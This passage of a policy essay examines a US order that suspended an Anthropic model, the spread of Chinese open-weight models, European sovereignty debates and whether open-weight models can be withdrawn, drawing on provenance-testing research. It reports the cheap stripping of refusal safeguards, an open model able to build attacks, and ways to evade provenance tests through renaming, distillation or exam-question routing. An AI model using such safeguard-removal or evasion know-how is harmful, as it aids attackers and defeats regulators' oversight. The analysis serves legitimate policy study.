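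The trend after 1 July is harder to interpret. The open-weight share on Vercel's gateway kept rising, to 36 per cent in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). It reached a record 62 per cent on 22 August, according to Vercel's daily data, cited in Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). On 24 June, in the middle of the suspension, the share had been 28.4 per cent, slightly below the June average. If the suspension had led users to switch to open-weight models, the share should have grown fastest in late June, but it grew much faster in August.

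A lasting loss of trust in American hosts could produce slow growth of this kind, but so could good new models. In July, spending on open-weight models more than doubled as a share of Vercel's total, to 8.6 per cent. Nearly all the extra money went to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which do the long programming tasks that people had mostly given to closed models. Both cost over eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek, so these customers were not choosing on price alone. GLM-5.2 is also the model that the order most plausibly helped, because programmers who had just lost Fable 5 had a reason to try it that week.

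Vercel also found that Fable 5 returned to almost exactly its earlier daily volume, but that nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. The high share of new teams does not show that the early users left, because the model had been available for only about four days in June but for all of July. If 100 teams had tried it in June and all of them came back, another 900 new teams in July would give the same figure. Some early users probably did leave or cut back, since many more teams were producing the same volume, possibly because they found the price too high.

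The published data therefore do not show that the order caused any measurable share of the growth in open-weight use. The order could still have added a few points in June and some early interest in GLM-5.2. It could also have affected companies that run downloaded models privately, since nobody has counted them.

### Companies that changed models

The Chinese commentary *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (王, 2026) links the order to three companies that built their own models on Chinese ones: Cursor, which makes a programming tool; Harvey, which sells AI to law firms; and Thomson Reuters, an information company. It argues that such firms feared that a government might cut off a model, or that its supplier might raise the price or start competing with them.

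The dates fit the second fear better. Cursor released its model, built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in March, three months before the order. Its announcement did not mention the Chinese base model, but developers found that model's name in the technical data within a day.

Thomson Reuters and Harvey, which announced their adapted open-weight models in August, gave reasons unrelated to export controls. Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen to review documents, work it had previously given to Claude. Its technology chief, Joel Hron, said a company could get useful results at lower cost by specialising an open model than by buying ever larger ones (Nolan, 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*). Harvey trained Kimi K3 further on legal work and said the result beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks.

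Lindy, a start-up that makes AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June. The timing fits the order more closely than in any other example, but Lindy also dropped the Claude models that the order did not cover. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, cited cost, saying the company's spending curve had "crash[ed] to the ground". The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also gave cost as its reason for switching, according to Fortune (2026).

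An American company that fears its own government's orders may not be much safer with a Chinese model. The Commerce Department put Z.AI on a trade blacklist in 2025, as Quartz notes. Many American users also reach Chinese models through paid hosting companies that keep the users' data in the United States, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). Commerce could send those hosts a letter too.

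### Europe's response

A company can change models on Vercel's gateway by editing one line of code, but a government that wants its own frontier model needs data centres, power stations and several years. The order might therefore have a large effect on investment that does not appear in the usage figures for 2026. A European model would also protect Europeans from an American order as long as it ran on servers outside American control, even if it were not open-weight.

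The European Commission's spokesperson for technological sovereignty, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode showed again why Europe needed more technological independence. In *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council wrote that a foreign "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical. The council wanted France and Europe to build their own frontier research, reserve computing power for European developers and recruit engineers from abroad. It also worried that fear of dangerous models would be used to justify restrictions on open-source AI, which it considered necessary for independent audits.

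German researchers made similar demands in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin said Europe had to develop and run capable models itself. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", referring to the aircraft maker that European governments built up together to compete with American ones.

Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, named the French developer Mistral in June as one of the alternatives that companies and governments would consider. But Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen thought Mistral had "fallen far behind" in the previous two years, and that any new European company would lack large data centres and enough electricity. Mistral is not among the eight leading developers in the OpenRouter table for June.

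Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not develop models that compete with Mythos or Fable 5, even with more money, and should secure access to American ones by contract. European governments could tie those contracts to investment in data centres and back them with credible threats on trade. This would be much cheaper than building a rival to Anthropic. But a contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the company could not lawfully serve foreigners without a licence. Röttger's plan therefore needs a commitment from the US government, which the trade threats are presumably meant to obtain.

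European executives were cautious. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) that almost nobody had previously taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously. He advised companies to reduce their most critical dependencies while alternatives matured, since complete independence would cost too much. Arno Schäfer, chief executive of the Finnish cloud company UpCloud, said the conversation with customers had changed, a shift that would benefit UpCloud as a competitor of the American cloud companies. In a survey by the cloud platform CUDO Compute, 43 per cent of organisations still put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty when deciding where to run AI.

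In Asia, the founder of the South Korean start-up Upstage called for as much self-reliance as possible. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences. This would replace one American supplier with another under the same export law.

These statements and proposals committed no money. A budget or large contract that a government publicly justified by citing the order would be much better evidence of a shift in investment. Z.AI's rising share price is weak evidence because investors were also reacting to a new model and had already pushed the shares up more than eightfold since January.

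Open-weight models could give Europe some independence sooner, since a European host can run a Chinese or American model today. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against relying on such models. Commercial companies release weights because it suits them, and he thought Europe needed several developers of its own in case those companies stop.

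## What it would take to withdraw an open-weight model

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) expects Chinese open-weight models to be harder to trace than Huawei's telecoms equipment, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products. Two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, made the comparison in a report on American companies' use of these models, published on 20 November 2026. Phone companies, most of them small and rural, had bought the Huawei equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it.

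The chairmen used three companies as examples. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had used 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on each. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, built its model on one of Moonshot's.

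Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen warned that removing such models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The companies' evidence suggests that it would be quicker. Replacing a model doesn't require physical work on phone masts, as replacing network equipment can. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, and said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

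The difficulty of finding the models is a better reason to expect a withdrawal to take years. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer, so there are no invoices to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the previous year's downloads from the leading site for open models, but a download count does not show who is still running which models.

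The chairmen's twelve recommendations include keeping Chinese-developed models out of federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow waiver procedure, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. None of these measures alone would stop Airbnb from using Qwen to answer its guests.

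### Download sites and hosting companies

To go further, a government could start with the download sites. It could order Hugging Face to take down a model's page, remove the versions other people have made from it, and refuse new uploads. Officials could check the result within minutes. The order would slow the arrival of new users, but at first it would not affect existing use, because everyone who runs the model already has the file.

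Hugging Face would also struggle to find every version of a banned model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that the site held 2.9 million repositories in July 2026 and that more than 60 per cent of its models list no parent model. Somebody could re-upload the banned model under a new name. People could also download it from ModelScope, which Alibaba runs in China, or through BitTorrent, which was used to share LLaMA in 2023.

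Companies that run the model for others and charge by the token are a better target. An order to stop serving the model would take effect immediately and probably cover a large share of business use of the biggest models, since few firms own enough chips to run one. Nobody knows the exact share, because published usage figures leave out private machines. The order would not affect customers who use the Chinese developers' own services unless the government also blocked those.

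Customers could get round such an order by renting servers and loading their own copy of the model. Airbnb's adapted Qwen models already run on a service provider's infrastructure, so an order that applied only to ready-made access to models might not cover them. The government could extend the order to rented servers, but the companies that own them would then have to know what their customers run, and many customers pay for the assurance that nobody will inspect this. A customer could also move to a host in another country.

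### Companies and private users

Ordering a company to remove the model from its product can end a lot of the model's use at once. If Airbnb replaced Qwen, 80,000 exchanges a day would move to another model. Large firms also generally obey such orders, because they have lawyers and a reputation to protect.

The government has the most power over companies that want to sell to it. The No Adversarial AI Act, which PYMNTS describes, would go further than October's instruction to remove DeepSeek by permanently barring federal agencies from buying or running models from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Moolenaar and a Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, lead the bill in the House. A CNBC report carried by Slashdot in July noted that private American companies could still use Chinese models.

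Such rules depend on suppliers knowing and disclosing what is in their products. Cursor's announcement, for example, left out the Moonshot model. A contractor may buy software from a firm that bought part of it from another firm, without any of them asking which model it contains. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the global supply chain for AI software is extremely hard to audit, whichever country the software comes from. Requiring suppliers to provide a bill of materials would help with honest suppliers and give the government grounds to punish false statements.

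Contract terms can also exclude more than officials intend. In August, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies. They complained, among other things, that the clause might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

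A withdrawal order is hardest to enforce against people who run the model on their own hardware. A law could forbid them to keep or use it, and most companies would comply. Anyone else could keep using it in secret, because the model needs no connection to its developer. The House committees found an extreme case in Chinese procurement records. One military project called for installing four Chinese companies' models on an isolated network, where no foreign government could stop or even observe their use.

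### Recognising a renamed model

Each of these orders requires someone to recognise the model after other people have changed it. They may have fine-tuned it (trained it further on new examples), rounded its numbers to save space, deleted some of those numbers (pruning), or merged it with another model. They may then have renamed the result without mentioning where it came from.

An inspector who can get the file can usually identify the original model from the weights. Fine-tuning barely changes most of a model's weights, so a descendant still resembles its parent. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads a few hundred megabytes of a file and compares them with samples from known models, which takes about two minutes. In a test on real models from Hugging Face, it identified the correct parent in all 13 cases and produced no false positives in 107 comparisons between unrelated models.

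This is a good result, but the test was small. If the 107 comparisons were independent, the true false alarm rate could still be nearly 3 per cent. Even at a rate of 0.1 per cent, a site that ran the test once on each of 2.9 million repositories would wrongly flag about 2,900 models. The tool also returned "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded an existing model from 32 layers to 48. Bin Adil and Aamir had expected this, because their tool cannot yet line up models with different numbers of layers.

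Other researchers have found similar strengths and gaps. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared more than 110 pairs of models. Earlier weight tests reliably recognised two models built on the same base, but they often could not tell models of different sizes in one company's series from models by unrelated developers. Chen and colleagues' proposed method separates these groups much better. The earlier tests' weakness matters if a government bans everything a company makes, though inspectors could reduce the problem by keeping a sample of each official release. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that some older weight tests performed worse on heavily fine-tuned models, while a newer one scored close to the maximum on all of them.

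A high similarity score does not settle a dispute between companies over whether one model was derived from another. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the weight patterns of Huawei's Pangu model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Qwen, the group's analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could repeat it. A government that fined someone on such evidence would need an expert whom a judge could question.

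### Testing a model through its answers

Often the inspector can only question a chatbot, without access to the model behind it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test that compares a suspect model's answers with those of the model it may derive from. On more than 600 small models, with at most 4 billion parameters each, 90 to 95 per cent of the matches the test reported were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true matches. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), however, describes tests that look for similar outputs as "not always reliable".

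A newer method uses a model's mistakes to identify models derived from it. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) picks 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in an unusual way, then puts them to the suspected derivative. Shared wrong answers suggest that the suspect descends from the original. In one example, a fine-tuned version of an Alibaba model matched the original's answers on 39 of the 40 questions, while another Alibaba model that does not descend from it matched on 10.

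Zhang and colleagues tried this on 770 pairs of models. The method caught 87.8 per cent of the related pairs, with the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the unrelated ones. Four earlier methods caught between 7 and 19 per cent. They did badly mainly because the two models in a pair often received their questions in different formats, as they would in real products. When both received plain text, the best of the earlier methods caught about 82 per cent.

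Suppose an inspector uses the newer test on 1,000 online services, 50 of which secretly run a banned model. It would catch

50 × 0.878 ≈ 44

of them, and would wrongly flag

950 × 0.01 ≈ 10

of the others. Almost one accusation in five would be false. That is good enough for deciding whom to investigate. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that nobody should use the test as the sole basis for enforcement.

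They also did not test it against anyone trying to cheat. Most of their questions come from a well-known public exam set, so the operator of a service could train the model to answer such questions differently, or send anything that looked like an exam question to another model.

Developers can plant a mark in a model before release, such as a secret phrase that triggers a particular reply. Fine-tuning often destroys such marks, and pruning destroys even more. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) reports that after 40 per cent of a model's weights were removed, only 9 to 20 per cent of the marks planted with the paper's own method survived, compared with 2 to 11 per cent for older methods. A Chinese developer also has no obvious reason to plant a mark that would help American officials.

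Distillation is the most thorough way to disguise a model because the new model shares none of the original's weights. A weight test therefore cannot connect the two, though a test based on their answers sometimes can. The House chairmen accuse Chinese developers of copying American models this way. An American firm could likewise distill a banned Chinese model, and the government would have to decide whether the result counted as the same model.

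### Licences and safety fixes

Most people who hold copies have a legal right to them. Open licences such as Apache 2.0, which Alibaba has used for many Qwen models, give permanent permission to use a model for free. A developer can put stricter terms on its next version, but it cannot take back permission for the old one. Some Chinese developers' new licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, but those users can keep using the copies they already have.

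A government can override a licence for people under its own law, but it cannot easily give orders to a developer in Beijing. The usual American penalties are also poorly suited to the problem. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, is already on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, which restricts what Americans may send to the company, but people who download its models send it nothing.

Even a cooperative developer could not repair copies that others had already downloaded. Anthropic could put Fable 5's new classifier between the model and every user because the model was hosted. Moonshot could publish a safer version of Kimi, but everyone with a copy would decide for themselves whether to install it. Companies would probably install a fix for a fault that hurts them, such as a tendency to write insecure code, but someone who wants the model to write attack code would keep the old version.

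That person could also strip the safeguards from the new model. In September an American developer reported that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks on its own, at about the level of Mythos Preview. According to the House report, cutting the Z.AI model's refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent costs an estimated $4,400.

### How many copies would survive

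Imagine a government that was far better at finding copies than any has been so far. It finds and deletes each copy with a probability of 99 per cent, and its success with one copy does not affect its chances with another. If there are 100 copies, the chance that it gets all of them is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37,

or 37 per cent. With 1,000 copies the chance is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004 per cent.

| Copies | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives | Same chance if the government finds 99.9% |
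|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 100 | Practically zero | 0.005% |

If a model had 1,000 copies, the government would need a 99.93 per cent chance of finding each one to have even odds of deleting them all. Popular open-weight models have far more copies than that. *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (Minevich, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen family has passed a billion downloads, although many of those are repeat downloads by the same users or their software.

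In practice, copies are not deleted independently of one another. A company that obeys an order deletes all its copies together, which helps the government. But the remaining copies would mostly belong to people who hid them, and those people are more likely than the average holder to misuse the model. Any one of them could also share the file again.

The calculation counts files, and a file does no harm until someone runs it. For a very large model, ten surviving copies may matter little if their owners cannot afford the chips. How much comfort this gives depends on what the owner wants to do. Suppose the model needs eight chips that rent for $3 an hour each. Running it all year would cost

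8 × $3 × 24 × 365 ≈ $210,000,

but running it for a week would cost about $4,000. The first figure would put off many small businesses, while the second would hardly trouble a criminal gang that expected to rob a bank. The gang would still need a company willing to rent it the chips, so that company may be the last chokepoint.

### The argument over bans

The House chairmen have two main worries about Chinese models. A ban would do much more about one of them, that American companies will come to depend on models whose behaviour Beijing can influence. The chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This kind of harm falls on the people who use the model, so each company that stops using it is safer, almost regardless of how many copies survive elsewhere.

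Supporters of limits on hosting and procurement can therefore reasonably argue that they don't need to find every copy. American sanctions cut the use of Tornado Cash by 72 per cent without deleting anything. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies left to themselves would always ignore security to save money. The chairmen's proposed limits also apply where a hidden fault would do the most damage.

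The committees' fear of dependence is less convincing for models that companies have already downloaded. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, Airbnb's copy of Qwen would keep working, and Airbnb would lose access only to future versions. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of user data going directly to China.

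The chairmen also worry about attackers. Over a few days in late September and early October, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports the chairmen cite, the attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Neither a rule about American federal contractors nor a ban on DeepSeek in every American company would have affected that attack.

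Minevich, an investor who advises technology companies, calls a ban "a tariff on your own developers". He accepts caution for sensitive government and defence work but objects to anything broader. The House report supports his point about the burden on developers. In the latest ranking that the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Firms that had to give up the Chinese models would have to use a weaker open model or pay for a closed one, while criminals would ignore the ban.

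Banning a single model would also leave plenty of substitutes. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* profiles four Chinese model families and describes a field of many developers, who design their models to be inexpensive to run and to suit many uses. Banning all of them would avoid that problem but place a greater burden on American users.

A broad ban on hosting could make misuse harder to detect. A company that serves a model can notice that a customer is using it to scan bank networks, and close the account. If lawful hosts have to drop the model, its remaining users will run it privately or go to hosts that don't check how it is used. It may be better to let lawful hosts continue if they monitor for abuse.

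The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) proposes that the Commerce Department set out good practice for cloud companies that run models from untrusted developers, and publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. Thousands of people could have downloaded the weights by then, but the assessment could still help a hosting company that had not yet decided whether to offer the model, or a power company considering using it.

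The narrow limits on government work and critical infrastructure seem worthwhile, provided the government allows reasonable time to replace models already in use. The case for banning the models from ordinary businesses is much weaker, because a ban would put most of the burden on firms like DoorDash and do almost nothing about the most frightening risk the chairmen describe.

### Deciding before release

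Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it holds every copy. It can fix the model, delay it, offer it only as a hosted service or never release it. No one has this much control after publication, which is why California's vetoed bill put its main duty on open-weight developers at the moment of release.

A review before release should assume that users will remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Testing how well the filters work is reasonable for a hosted model, but testers of an open-weight model need to know what it can do after someone has spent a few thousand dollars removing them. If it can then break into banks' computer systems, better filters will not make it safe to publish.

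A developer could also run the model as a hosted service for some months before publishing the weights, so that the public would do much of the testing while the developer could still withdraw it. Amazon found the weakness in Fable 5 during hosted use. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the discovery would have come too late for a withdrawal.

The delay would hold up researchers who need the weights and small companies that cannot afford the hosted version. It would also achieve little if another developer published an equally capable model in the meantime. Reviewers would therefore have to judge marginal risk, as NTIA did in 2024.

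Both sides of the argument over bans want the United States to produce better open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees asked whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. Minevich wants government purchasing to support an alternative. American models might well reduce dependence on China, but they would be just as hard to withdraw, and attackers could download them too. Washington could, however, examine them before release if it extends its voluntary reviews to open-weight models, as officials were considering in August.

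Only the developer and the Chinese government can stop a Chinese model's weights from being released. If Beijing restricts foreign access to its most advanced models, it will probably do so for commercial or strategic reasons, but the restriction would still keep those weights out of circulation. Other governments could try to negotiate the same restraint for models that are dangerous to everyone, including China. Such an agreement could cover the next Qwen model, but it wouldn't withdraw weights that companies already have, such as the Qwen model at Airbnb.
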